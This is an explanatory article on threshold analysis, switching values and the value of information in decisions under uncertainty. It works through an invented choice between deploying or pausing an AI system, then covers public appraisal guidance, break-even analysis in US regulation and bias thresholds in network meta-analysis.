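# Threshold analysis and scenario discovery: finding the assumptions that change a risk decision

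## When an assumption changes the decision and not only the estimate

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's results depend on its inputs and assumptions. Models of cost and risk need inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as a failure rate or a price ten years from now, so analysts vary those inputs and see how the result changes. Many analysts vary one input at a time. Global sensitivity analysis, which dates from the early 1990s, covers the full range of uncertainty in every input. The review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) describes it as measuring how much each input contributes to the overall variability of the output.

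Someone choosing between two actions often needs to know which inputs could change the choice. One input can double the estimated loss without changing which action is better, while another that barely affects the estimate can change the decision. Threshold analysis is any analysis that looks for the input values at which the recommended action changes. The idea is old in applied economics. In *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models*, Pannell (1997) listed finding the values "where the optimal strategy changes" among the uses of sensitivity analysis, and included the difference in results between two strategies among the things a modeller might watch.

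### Deploy now or pause for a year

For example, suppose a developer has an advanced AI system ready and has two options: deploy now, or pause for a year of safety work. People do argue about this choice. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The numbers below are invented, and a "unit" can stand for any common measure of harm.

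| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of catastrophe if the developer deploys now | 4% |
| r | Fraction of that probability that the pause removes | 50% |
| L | Loss if the catastrophe happens | 100 units |
| C | Cost of the year's delay | 1 unit |
| B | Background loss that occurs under both options | between 0 and 50 units |

The developer also needs a decision rule, which is a way to choose an option from the results. Here the rule is to choose the option with the smaller expected loss, meaning the average of the losses with and without the catastrophe, weighted by the probability of each.

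- Deploy now: p × L + B = 4 + B
- Pause: p × (1 − r) × L + C + B = 2 + 1 + B = 3 + B

The net benefit difference is the value of one option minus the value of the other, and its sign decides the recommendation. For pausing over deploying it is

p × r × L − C = 2 − 1 = 1 unit.

It is positive, so the developer should pause. The decision boundary is the set of input combinations at which the two options tie, here those with p × r × L = C. With L and C at their base values, the boundary includes p = 2% with r = 50% and p = 10% with r = 10%.

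### An input that moves the total and never the choice

B appears in both expected losses, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Yet it has by far the largest influence on the estimate. Suppose B is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 50 and p anywhere from 0 to 8%, with the two independent and the other inputs at their base values. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is the square of its range divided by 12. That is about 208 for B and about 5.3 for p × L, which runs from 0 to 8 units. In a global sensitivity analysis of the loss from deploying, B would therefore account for 97.5% of the variance and p for 2.5%.

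A manager who funded research by that ranking would put the money into measuring B, which would not improve this choice. Learning p could improve it. There is a one in four chance that p is under 2%, where deploying is better, and in those cases the developer saves half a unit on average by switching. Finding out p before choosing is therefore worth at most 0.125 units (one quarter times one half). Decision analysts call this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information, or information value for short. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed using information value to measure decision sensitivity, which is how much the uncertainty in an input matters to the choice, as opposed to output sensitivity, which is how much it matters to the estimate.

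(One wrinkle: all this concerns expected loss. If the analyst left the catastrophe in the model as a random event that either happens or doesn't, it would bring about 384 units of variance by itself, more than B. But no amount of research before the decision would settle that draw. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend averaging over such irreducible chance first, where the decision rule allows it, and then looking at what someone could actually learn.)

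Official guidance on appraising public spending builds the cancellation in from the start. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Relevant costs and benefits* tells appraisers to count the costs and benefits that the decision at hand can affect. B fails that test. But it fails because of how the example sets B up, and there are at least three ways for a real background loss to come back in:

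- The pause changes it. If pausing raised the background loss by more than 1 unit, a fiftieth of B's range, deploying would win.
- The decision rule isn't a plain difference. With B = 0 the pause cuts expected loss from 4 to 3, a quarter. With B = 50 it cuts it from 54 to 53, less than 2%. A board that insisted on a 10% improvement would pause in one world and deploy in the other, for the same 1-unit gain.
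- B is correlated with p. Then a measurement of B is also indirect evidence about p, and it can be worth something for that reason.

Exact cancellation is rare outside toy examples, but Straub and colleagues found something close to it in a real decision. Swiss planners had three candidate sites for a deep nuclear waste repository, and one of their 13 criteria was erosion, measured as the probability that the repository lies exposed at the surface within a million years. The uplift rate, or how fast the rock rises, accounted for a large share of the variance in that probability at every site. Faster uplift raised the probability at all three sites by different amounts, so the effect did not cancel. But the ranking of the sites never changed, and Nördlich Lägern had the lowest exposure probability at every uplift rate, so the information value of the uplift rate was zero.

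### Inputs that decide the choice from outside the estimate

An assumption can also change the decision without affecting the estimate. The expected loss from deploying now is p × L + B, which doesn't include r, so an analyst who studied only that plan would find zero sensitivity to r. But whether to pause depends partly on r: at r = 20%, the pause prevents 0.8 units of expected loss and costs 1.

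Straub and colleagues give a worked example with the same feature. An owner chooses among three systems for protection against extreme loads. The systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros, and the more expensive ones are stronger. The middle one has the lowest total of cost and expected damage, so the owner would choose it. The strength of the cheapest system is the uncertainty that matters most to the choice, with an information value of 459,000 euros, compared with 81,000 for the strength of the middle system. The cheapest system might turn out to be strong enough, in which case the extra 2 million euros for the middle one would be wasted. An analysis of damage under the middle system could not have shown that this uncertainty matters.

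Unlike output sensitivity, decision sensitivity also depends on how close the choice is. Straub and colleagues' second application is a flood basin on the Danube in Bavaria. At a discount rate of 2% a year, they estimated that the basin would cost 41.8 million euros and reduce expected flood damage by 48.5 million. The uncertainty about indirect damage had an information value of 215,000 euros and a first-order Sobol' index of 0.34, which means that it explained 34% of the output's variance by itself. When they lowered the discount rate to 1%, future benefits counted for more and the net benefit rose to 27.7 million. The Sobol' indices stayed the same, but the information value of every uncertain input dropped to practically nothing. No plausible value of indirect damage would now change the decision to build the basin.

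Variance-based output sensitivity is still the right measure for someone whose job is to publish a good estimate. The MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of decision-based sensitivity analysis, part of an online guide to uncertainty in computer simulators, points out that the variance-based method is a special case of the decision-based one. A decision problem consists of a set of possible decisions and a loss function, which gives the penalty for each decision under each set of true inputs. If the decision is which number to report and the penalty is the squared error, then each input's Sobol' index equals the value of learning that input as a share of the value of learning all the inputs. A developer choosing between two options has a different loss function and should expect a different ranking of the inputs.

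### Two questions, and when there is no point in asking them

Threshold methods are used to find how far one assumption would have to move, with the others fixed, before the choice changes. For a choice between two options, this point is the switching value, such as the 2% for p above. The methods are also used to find which combinations of assumptions change the choice, including combinations of shifts that would not change it on their own. If p falls from 4% to 3%, the pause still prevents 1.5 units of loss for a cost of 1. If r falls from 50% to 30%, it prevents 1.2. If both happen, it prevents 0.9, which is less than the cost, so the developer should deploy.

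Sometimes no value of an input changes the decision. Goda and Yamada (2021), in *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty*, define the threshold for an input as the set of values at which the expected difference between the two best options is zero, and note that this set can be empty. One option is then better whatever the input's value. Suppose everyone agreed that p lies between 3% and 8%, r between 40% and 60%, and C between 0.5 and 1.1, with L still at 100. In the case least favourable to pausing, the pause prevents 1.2 units at a cost of 1.1, so pausing is better throughout these ranges and no assumption within them changes the decision. The Swiss repository was a similar case for erosion. Every uncertain input had an information value of zero, which Straub and colleagues took to show that more data on the inputs would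 not change the choice of site. Such results hold only for the ranges tested. If C could be as high as 1.3 in the pausing example, some combinations of values would favour not pausing.

An assumption can also change the choice but make little difference to the outcome. Near a threshold the two options are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one just past it loses little. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, reexamined a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer, in which the best treatment gave an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had used thresholds and judged the choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen assigned probability distributions to the inputs and found that perfect knowledge of any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of those 108 weeks. The input with the highest information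 value was one that the threshold analysis had not flagged.

Pannell's advice on reporting results depends on whether the best option changes and how much a wrong choice loses. If X is best in almost any plausible scenario, the analyst should recommend X. If the best option varies, the analyst should say which circumstances call for which option when errors cause large losses, and tell people to do as they like when the losses are small. If wrongly rejecting X loses far more than wrongly choosing it, the recommendation is "if in doubt, do X". The deploy-or-pause example leans towards this last case when p is anywhere from 0 to 8%, because a needless pause loses at most 1 unit and a wrong deployment up to 3.

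### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The information values above assume an agreed probability distribution for p, which may not exist. Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. This definition follows *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study of long-term policy from the research organisation RAND. Some later definitions are narrower. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economy, uses the term for cases where nobody can assign a particular probability distribution. It reports that the most common response is to try different models and values and check whether the results hold qualitatively.

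The developer's choice qualifies on all three counts. People disagree about whether a pause lowers the risk at all (the model), about p (the probability), and about how many years of delay would be as bad as a catastrophe (the values). Estimates of p vary very widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the public questions of this kind. It asked separately about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population and about one caused directly by AI. This separation is useful because the comparison should include only risks that the developer's choice can change.

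You can find a threshold by arithmetic on p × r × L − C, without judging which values of p are likely. Each party can then see whether its disagreement with the others affects the decision. Irving's 50% is about the whole development of such systems, not one deployment, but suppose someone held p = 50% for this deployment. By that estimate, the pause would prevent 25 units of loss. By a colleague's estimate of 4%, it would prevent 2. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but both should pause, so they don't need to settle the disagreement for this decision. A third colleague at 1% should deploy, so the disagreement with that colleague is the one to spend time on. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, calls the usual procedure "agree on assumptions" and the reverse "agree on decisions". The reverse procedure starts from a proposed action and looks for the conditions under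 which it fails.

In a similar case, the United States Congress was debating in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would, but both assumed that after a large attack a future Congress would pay nothing to property owners without insurance. Few people would want to put a probability distribution on that compensation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND analysts varied it from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, as part of robust decision making, a method that tests plans over many possible futures. The agencies' conclusion reversed at almost any level above zero, so the analysts didn't need to predict how much Congress would pay.

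Researchers disagree about how far an analysis can go without probabilities. Felli and Hazen take the Bayesian position that all uncertainty should have a probability distribution, and their cancer example shows what a threshold by itself leaves out. Lempert and colleagues argue that when the parties dispute the predictions, insisting on them leads to gridlock or overconfidence. Pannell takes a middle position, that leaving probabilities out keeps the analysis simple enough for people to understand and believe, but the modeller then relies on the decision maker to weight each scenario properly. In the example, the developer who learns that the choice depends on whether p is above 2% still has to judge whether it is.

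## Break-even and switching values for one assumption

Finding and using a switching value, also called a break-even value, takes five steps:

1. Write down the net benefit difference between the two options.
2. Set it to zero.
3. Solve for the input in question, with the others at their base values.
4. Work out how far the answer lies from the input's base value, usually as a percentage.
5. Judge whether the true value could plausibly lie that far away.

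In the deploy-or-pause example, setting p × r × L − C to zero and rearranging gives a formula for each input.

| Input | Base value | Formula | Switching value | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, probability of catastrophe | 4% | C ÷ (r × L) | 2% | −50% |
| r, fraction the pause removes | 50% | C ÷ (p × L) | 25% | −50% |
| L, loss from catastrophe | 100 | C ÷ (p × r) | 50 | −50% |
| C, cost of delay | 1 | p × r × L | 2 | +100% |

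If the other inputs are right, a pause that removes more than 25% of the risk is worth the year's delay, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 40% or 60%. The switching value for L makes a hard value judgment easier, because the developer only has to decide whether the catastrophe would be at least 50 times as bad as the delay, rather than exactly how many times as bad.

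### How to read the percentage

All three figures are −50% because the model multiplies p, r and L together, so halving any one of them halves the loss prevented. The pause prevents 2 units of loss at a cost of 1, a benefit-cost ratio of 2, so it breaks even if one input is half its estimated value. The percentage only restates the benefit-cost ratio, and the developer can't use it to decide which of the three inputs to worry about.

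The percentage change needed to reach the switching value also depends on how the analyst expresses the input. If the probability of catastrophe is 4% and its switching value is 2%, the change is −50%. If the analyst uses the probability of no catastrophe instead, the change is from 96% to 98%, or about +2%. A reader might feel safe seeing "−50%" but alarmed seeing "+2%", although both describe the same break-even point.

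The last step, where the analyst compares the switching value with what people know about the input, therefore matters most. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8%, it has a one in four chance of being below its switching value. If everyone agrees that r is between 40% and 60%, its switching value of 25% is outside that range. Both switching values are 50% away from the base, but only p could change the decision.

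### Inputs with no switching value, or with several

The background loss B has no switching value, because it cancels out of the difference. For the colleague who put p at 1%, the switching value of r is 1 ÷ (1% × 100), or 100%, so the pause would have to remove all the risk to break even. At p = 0.5% the formula gives 200%, a value r can't take, so no degree of success in the safety work could justify the delay.

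An input that affects the model in more than one way can have several switching values. Suppose that riskier systems are also harder to fix, so that the pause removes a fraction equal to 54% minus p. At the base value of p that is still 50%. The options now tie when 100 × p × (54% − p) = 1, a quadratic equation with solutions near 1.9% and 52%, and pausing is better only between them. Below 1.9% there is too little risk to be worth a year's delay, and above 52% the year does too little good. (With a risk above 52% a sensible developer would do neither, which suggests that the model is missing an option.)

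The discount rate is the standard example of an assumption with more than one break-even value. Suppose a project costs 100 now, pays 230 after one year and costs 132 to clean up after two. Its net present value is zero at discount rates of 10% and 20%, and positive only between them. An analyst who searched upwards from zero and stopped at the first break-even rate might conclude that every rate above 10% favours the project. Plotting net present value over the whole plausible range of rates avoids that mistake.

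### Three or more options

Suppose that the developer could also choose a short pause, which would remove 30% of the risk at a cost of 0.4 units. Leaving out B, the expected losses are 100p for deploying, 70p + 0.4 for the short pause and 50p + 1 for the full year. At p = 4% these come to 4, 3.2 and 3 units, so the year's pause is still best. Over the whole range of p:

- below about 1.3%, deploying is best;
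- between about 1.3% and 3%, the short pause is best;
- above 3%, the year's pause is best.

The old switching value of 2% no longer matters because, although deploying and the year's pause still tie there at 2 units each, the short pause loses only 1.8. The recommendation is also more fragile than it looked, since it changes if p falls by only a quarter, to 3%. As long as the recommended option remains the best, adding rivals can move the nearest switching value closer to the base value but never further away. An analyst should therefore compare the recommended option with every rival and report the nearest tie on each side of the base value.

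### Switching values in the UK Green Book

*The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, requires British officials to calculate switching values alongside their sensitivity analysis. It defines a switching value as the value a key assumption would have to take for an option to stop being value for money. The 2022 edition defined it as the value at which the recommendation would pass to another option or the proposal would not win funding, which is closer to the definition used here.

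A supplement from June 2026, HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), has a worked example about an invented project called Option Willow. The project needs an initial investment of £2,000,000 and runs for five years. After removing inflation and discounting at 3.5% a year, the Treasury values its benefits at £3,540,000 and its running costs at £958,000. The net present social value, meaning discounted benefits minus discounted costs, is £582,000. Setting that to zero and solving for the initial investment gives

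£3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000.

The investment could overrun by £582,000, or 29%, before Willow stopped paying for itself. The Treasury also allows trial and error, in which the official changes the number in the spreadsheet until the net value reaches zero. This is often the only practical method when an input enters the model in a complicated way.

The Treasury's figures are enough to calculate other switching values too. The benefits would have to fall by 16% to reduce the net value of £582,000 to zero. In the supplement's worst scenario for equipment costs, they are 40% higher in every year, which reduces the net value by £150,000. Equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to reduce it to zero. An official with a week to check Willow's assumptions should probably spend it on the benefits and the initial investment.

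The supplement's chapter on optimism bias, the tendency of project teams to underestimate costs, offers a starting point for judging whether a 29% overrun is plausible. For unusual civil engineering projects that lack better evidence of their own, the Treasury's upper-bound adjustment to capital costs is 66%. If Willow were such a project, a 29% overrun would be well within what officials should allow for.

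When there are several options, setting the net value to zero can overstate how far one option's costs could rise before another had a higher net value. Another table in the supplement happens to illustrate this with five invented ways to deal with pollution. The preferred option, Beech, expands a clean-up team and has a net value of £55 million, so its costs could rise by £55 million before its net value reached zero. But it would tie with business as usual, which has a net value of £25 million, after a rise of £30 million, and with Dogwood, a ban on the pollutant, after a rise of only £10 million. The fictional officials reject Dogwood for its lower net value. Cherry, a new technology, already has a net value £5 million higher than Beech's, but they reject it because it is riskier.

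The 2026 definition can cover all this, because the Treasury's judgement of value for money includes risk, unpriced effects and who gains or loses. The worked example, however, considers only the point at which net value reaches zero. An official who follows it for Beech would report a margin of £55 million, even though a £10 million rise could change the recommendation.

### Threshold analysis in US regulation

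US agencies use the same calculation for a different purpose. They generally have to show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs, and some benefits, such as privacy or dignity, have no obvious price. The official guidance is Circular A-4 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which has a 2003 and a 2023 version.

The 2003 version of OMB's *Circular No. A-4*, quoted in Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), says that agencies should carry out a threshold or "break-even" analysis if unquantified effects are likely to be important. The analysis finds how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. The circular also recommends sensitivity analysis to find "switch points", where the estimated net benefits change sign. The 2023 version uses softer wording in its introduction to benefit-cost analysis, saying that agencies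 "may also consider" a threshold analysis.

The 2003 text is almost certainly in force in 2026. In January 2025 the White House ordered OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the earlier one (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB made the same change to Circular A-94, a companion document on discount rates, in April 2025. An undated copy of OMB's public list, *Circulars*, still shows the 2023 versions of both, so it is probably older than these changes.

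The guidance matters for repealing rules as well as making them. Farber (2026) argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that federal agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. For a repeal, the break-even question is how large the lost benefits would have to be to outweigh the savings.

### Sunstein's case for asking how high the benefits would have to be

Unquantified benefits are common. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examined 45 cost-benefit analyses of major rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, the agency lacked the data to quantify whole categories of benefits and so left them out, even though it had described them as important, significant or substantial.

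Some of the omissions in this count would not have changed whether a rule went ahead. If a rule's quantified benefits already exceed all its costs, adding more benefits can't reverse the decision to adopt it, though it might justify a stricter rule. The missing benefits matter most to whether a rule is adopted when the quantified benefits fall short of the costs. Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, wants agencies to use break-even analysis in these cases.

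One of his examples is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, he writes, the monetised benefits were at least $200 million below the costs. The Department of Transportation defended the rule by pointing to the young children at risk, the anguish of parents who run over their own child, and easier parking. But it didn't do a formal break-even analysis, which would have shown how much these unpriced benefits had to be worth to justify the rule. At the government's figure of about $9 million per statistical life, the gap equals about 22 deaths. People can at least argue about whether the unpriced benefits are worth that much.

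The Department of Justice calculated a break-even value for a rule on wheelchair access to single-user toilets. For toilet rooms with doors that open outwards, the costs exceeded the monetised benefits by $454 million, or about $32.6 million a year over 54 years. The department expected disabled people to use the newly accessible rooms 677 million times a year. The rule therefore breaks even if safety, independence and freedom from humiliation are worth just under 5 cents per use ($32.6 million divided by 677 million).

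For doors that open inwards, the gap was $19.14 million a year and the department expected only 8.7 million uses, or about $2.20 per use. Both per-use figures are easier to think about than a total of hundreds of millions of dollars. They differ by a factor of about 45, so the case for one part of the rule is much stronger than the case for the other.

In Sunstein's example of a regulation to reduce prison rape, both the number of rapes prevented and the dollar value of preventing one are uncertain. The regulation costs $470 million a year, in a country where at least 160,000 prison rapes happen annually. If preventing one is worth $500,000, the regulation breaks even at 940 cases a year, or 0.6% of the total. (Sunstein gives 1,600, which fits a value of about $300,000, the low end of his range.) The agency can't say how many rapes the regulation will prevent, but at $500,000 each it only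 needs to believe that the number is above 940. Each dollar value has its own break-even number of cases, so the break-even points form a curve. The next section covers such combinations.

Sunstein says the method works best when the agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. The rule is justified if the lower bound is above the cost, and unjustified if the upper bound is below it. If the agency has no bounds, he suggests comparing the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as a statistical life. When there is nothing to compare it with, the analysis can still identify what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified.

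The comparison with the value of a statistical life is less decisive than it looks. In *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein imagines an accessibility rule that costs $1 billion a year and has $175 million in monetised benefits. He thinks the spending would be hard to defend if it helped only 200 people a year, because it would come to more than $46 million per person, against $7–9 million for a statistical life. But the $825 million shortfall divided by 200 is about $4.1 million, roughly half the value of a statistical life, so the rule would pass this test. Many people would still think $4.1 million per person is too much for access to a toilet, so the value of a statistical life is too high a ceiling to settle on its own whether the rule is worth its cost.

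### Farber's objections

Farber (2014) responds to Sunstein's proposal in *Breaking Bad*. He accepts that break-even analysis may sometimes be useful, but doubts that it should be the controlling test whenever agencies can't quantify everything. He points out that OMB itself treated it as only one aid to a decision, and concludes that the case for the method remains unproven.

Farber's first objection is that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to give a single estimate, so it may be optimistic to expect them to give reliable upper and lower limits. Groupthink and optimism can lead officials to set the upper limit of a risk too low. His examples of disasters that agencies failed to anticipate include terrorists flying passenger jets into buildings and a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns. Still, he grants that someone who can't say whether a risk is exactly 15%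 may be able to say that it lies between 10% and 20%. A small error in a bound could overturn the decision when the bound is close to the cost, but a bound would have to be badly wrong to overturn a decision based on a 5-cent break-even value.

A related problem is that the most likely value can be on one side of the threshold while a small chance of something much worse should decide the matter. Suppose that the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The most likely value is below the switching value of 2%, and a developer who asked only whether p was more likely than not to exceed 2% would deploy. But the average is

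0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%,

and at that value the pause prevents 1.45 units of expected loss for a cost of 1. Sunstein has an answer to this, since he tells agencies to work with expected values where they can. It is a good answer only if the agency thought to include the 20% possibility.

Farber also thinks that comparisons with known values can mislead. Sunstein had argued that it would be hard to value a modest improvement in water quality, or a sea otter, as highly as a human life. But the $9 million for a statistical life comes from the extra pay that workers want for slightly riskier jobs. In Sunstein's illustration, people will pay $90 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which scales up to $9 million. The value of a sea otter would come from tourism, ecology and people's wish to prevent animal suffering. Farber expects it to be below $9 million, but wouldn't be surprised if a blue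 whale's were higher. A modest improvement in a large body of water could also be worth more than $9 million to a fishery.

The framing of the question can also push the answer in either direction. Farber asks whether it would be worth the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake. If the answer is yes, ten factories that each discharge 12,000 gallons a day cause $30,000 of harm daily, or about $11 million a year. This framing can lead someone to agree that cleaner water is worth more than a statistical life, even if they would never have said so otherwise.

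Sunstein would reply that agencies can't avoid some valuation, because officials will spend only a certain amount to achieve a goal, whether or not they say so. Farber answers that they should then ask the public. When officials compare sea otters with people, he writes, they are in effect surveying a very small sample of government officials. Stated preference studies, which ask people what they would pay, reach a more representative group. But Sunstein distrusts these too, because people's answers seem to change little with the scale of the environmental problem. Neither of them has a reliable way to value an otter, which is a reason to prefer break-even analysis when any sensible valuation leads to the same decision.

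Finally, Farber complains that a break-even test encourages agencies to think in terms of yes or no. The Department of Justice's prison rape standards passed the test so easily that several commenters asked for stricter ones. The department refused, for reasons that Farber finds dubious. Yet an executive order required agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, and passing a break-even test doesn't show that a rule meets that requirement. Likewise, in the example with three options, the year's pause passes the test against deploying at p = 2.5%, with a loss of 2.25 units compared with 2.5, but the short pause loses only 2.15.

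Agencies can correct this fault in how they use the test by applying it to each increase in strictness. Moving from the short pause to the full year costs an extra 0.6 units and removes a further 20% of the risk, so it breaks even at p = 3%. OMB recommends this kind of incremental comparison of the costs and benefits of successively stricter rules.

### Masur and Posner's alternative

Masur and Posner criticise the practice from the opposite direction in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016). They ask how an agency that can't quantify a rule's benefits can know that they exceed the costs. When an agency says that the dignity of wheelchair users is worth at least $50 million, it has made an estimate, though only of the lower limit. They want regulators to give their best estimate even when the evidence is thin, and to update it in a Bayesian way as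 they learn more.

For the developer who was 90% confident in p = 1% and 10% in p = 20%, the starting estimate is the average of 2.9%, so the choice is to pause. Now suppose there is a test that catches 60% of the high-risk systems and wrongly fails 5% of the low-risk ones. If the system passes, the probability that it is high-risk is

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 4.5%.

The average p falls to about 1.85%, just below the switching value, so the developer should deploy. If the system fails, the average rises to about 12%, which makes the case for pausing much stronger.

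Both methods use the switching value in the same way. The expected loss rises in a straight line with p, so only the average value of p matters to this choice, and the rule is to pause if that average is above 2%. In a break-even analysis the developer only has to write "above 2%", whereas a Bayesian developer has to commit to an estimate, which other people can criticise and later compare with what happened. Stating an estimate also makes inconsistency harder to hide, because an agency that has valued privacy at one figure in one rule would have to explain a different figure in the next.

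Sunstein concedes that when break-even analysis helps, the reason may be that an official already has a rough sense of a lower or upper bound. But people can agree on a bound more easily than on an estimate, as with the colleagues who put p at 4% and 50% and could still agree to pause. When people disagree about which side of the threshold p is on, someone still has to make the judgement that Masur and Posner want written down.

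Farber suggests ways to make that judgement without relying on one official's guess. An agency could survey a wide group of experts about the probabilities, which would also help reduce groupthink. If several probability distributions seem plausible and nobody can choose between them, the agency could score each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected results.

Suppose the developer's experts can only narrow p to between 1% and 8%. Deploying then has an expected loss of 1 unit at best and 8 at worst, and pausing has 1.5 at best and 5 at worst. If w is the weight on the worst result, the scores are 1 + 7w for deploying and 1.5 + 3.5w for pausing. The weight is another assumption people will dispute, but it also has a switching value. The scores tie at w = 1/7, so anyone who gives the worst case more than about 14% of the weight should pause.

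## Combinations of assumptions and the distance to a changed decision

A switching value shows how far one assumption can move before the choice changes, if every other assumption is exactly right. In the deploy-or-pause example, p or r alone would have to fall by 50% before the developer should deploy. But a developer who has overestimated one input may well have overestimated another. If p and r both fall by about 29%, to 2.8% and 35%, the two options tie, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half. If L falls too, they tie when each of the three has fallen by about 21%. If C also rises by the same percentage as the other three fall, they tie at about 16.5%.

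People can easily mistake a list of switching values for a safe range. The switching values are 2% for p and 25% for r, so a reader might conclude that pausing is right whenever p is between 2% and 4% and r is between 25% and 50%. At the bottom corner of that range, with p at 2% and r at 25%, the pause prevents only half a unit of loss for a cost of 1. Deploying is in fact better over 39% of the range. If L can also be anywhere from its switching value of 50 up to 100, deploying is better over 73% of it. (These are shares of the range, not probabilities.)

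Errors can also offset each other. If p is 1.8%, below its switching value, but r is 60%, the pause prevents 1.08 units and is still barely worth it.

### Two-way threshold maps

A two-way threshold map plots two inputs against each other and shows the best option at every point. With p on the horizontal axis, r on the vertical axis, L at 100 and C at 1, the decision boundary is the curve p × r = 0.01. The curve starts at the top of the map at p = 1% and r = 100%, because below 1% even a pause that removed all the risk would prevent an expected loss smaller than C. It drops steeply to p = 2% and r = 50%, then flattens out through p = 4% and r = 25% to p = 10% and r = 10%. Pausing is better above and to the right of the curve, and deploying is better below and to the left.

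The base case, p = 4% and r = 50%, is on the pausing side of the curve. A line straight left from the base case meets the curve at p = 2%, and a line straight down meets it at r = 25%. These are the two switching values. A line from the base case towards the origin meets the curve at p = 2.8% and r = 35%, where both values have fallen by 29%.

The analyst can include a third input by drawing a curve on the same map for each of several values of that input. If the delay costs only 0.5 units, the boundary moves towards the origin, to p × r = 0.005. If it costs 2 units, the boundary is p × r = 0.02, which runs through the base case. Medical analysts also use these maps. The throat-cancer comparison that Felli and Hazen reexamined included three, one of which plotted quality of life after surgery against quality of life after radiation.

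### Measuring the distance

The distance to a changed decision is the size of the smallest change in the inputs that reaches the decision boundary. To measure it, the analyst has to choose how big a change in p counts as equal to a given change in r. The distance depends on this choice, and there is no neutral way to make it. The table gives the tie nearest the base case, by straight-line distance, for three choices of unit.

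| Unit for each input | Nearest tie |
|---|---|
| Percentage of the base value | p = 2.8%, r = 35% |
| Percentage points | p = 2.0%, r = 49.9% |
| Width of the plausible range, if p is 3–5% and r is 10–90% | p = 3.9%, r = 25.6% |

With the first unit, p and r look equally worrying. In percentage points, nearly all the movement is in p, which is only 2 points from its switching value, while r is 25 points from its own. With the third unit, nearly all of it is in r, because people know p fairly well and r hardly at all. The same model and base case can therefore make either input look like the weak one, depending on the unit. The third unit is usually the most useful because it compares each change with what people know, but it requires them to agree on the ranges. Felli and Hazen list the difficulty of defining a distance as a weakness of threshold-based measures, especially when several inputs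 vary at once.

Correlation matters as well. Suppose that the standard deviation of the error in p is 25% of its base value, and likewise for r, so that each switching value is 2 standard deviations away. The usual measure for correlated inputs is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

(a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where a and b are the changes in p and r in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, the nearest tie is 1.66 standard deviations away. If the correlation is +0.5, perhaps because one safety team has exaggerated both the danger and the value of its own work, the distance drops to 1.35. If the correlation is −0.5, perhaps because riskier systems are also harder to fix, it rises to 2.31. A low p then tends to come with a high r, and the two errors partly cancel.

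### Threshold analysis of medical treatment recommendations

Doctors often have many treatments for one condition and no trial that compares them all. A network meta-analysis combines trials that each compare a few of the treatments, and estimates how all of them rank. Some of those trials may be biased, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Guideline writers can grade the quality of each trial, but they can't tell from a poor grade whether the bias could change which treatment ranks first.

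Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, approached this as a threshold problem. For each comparison between two treatments, they looked for the size of bias that would change the recommendation, and for the treatment that would then replace the recommended one. They found the answers by changing the data step by step. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, replaced that search with a formula. Their method works like this:

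1. Fit the network model and recommend the treatment with the best expected effect.
2. For each trial result, calculate its influence, which is how far each estimated treatment effect moves when that result changes by one unit.
3. For each rival treatment, divide the recommended treatment's lead by the influence of the trial result on that lead. If the lead is 0.1 and each unit of change cuts it by 0.25, the two treatments tie after a change of 0.4.
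4. Keep the smallest change in each direction. Between the two lies the "invariant interval", within which the trial result can move without changing the recommendation.

The third step calculates a switching value for one piece of evidence. The formula works because the estimated effects change linearly with the data, whereas p × r = 0.01 is a curve.

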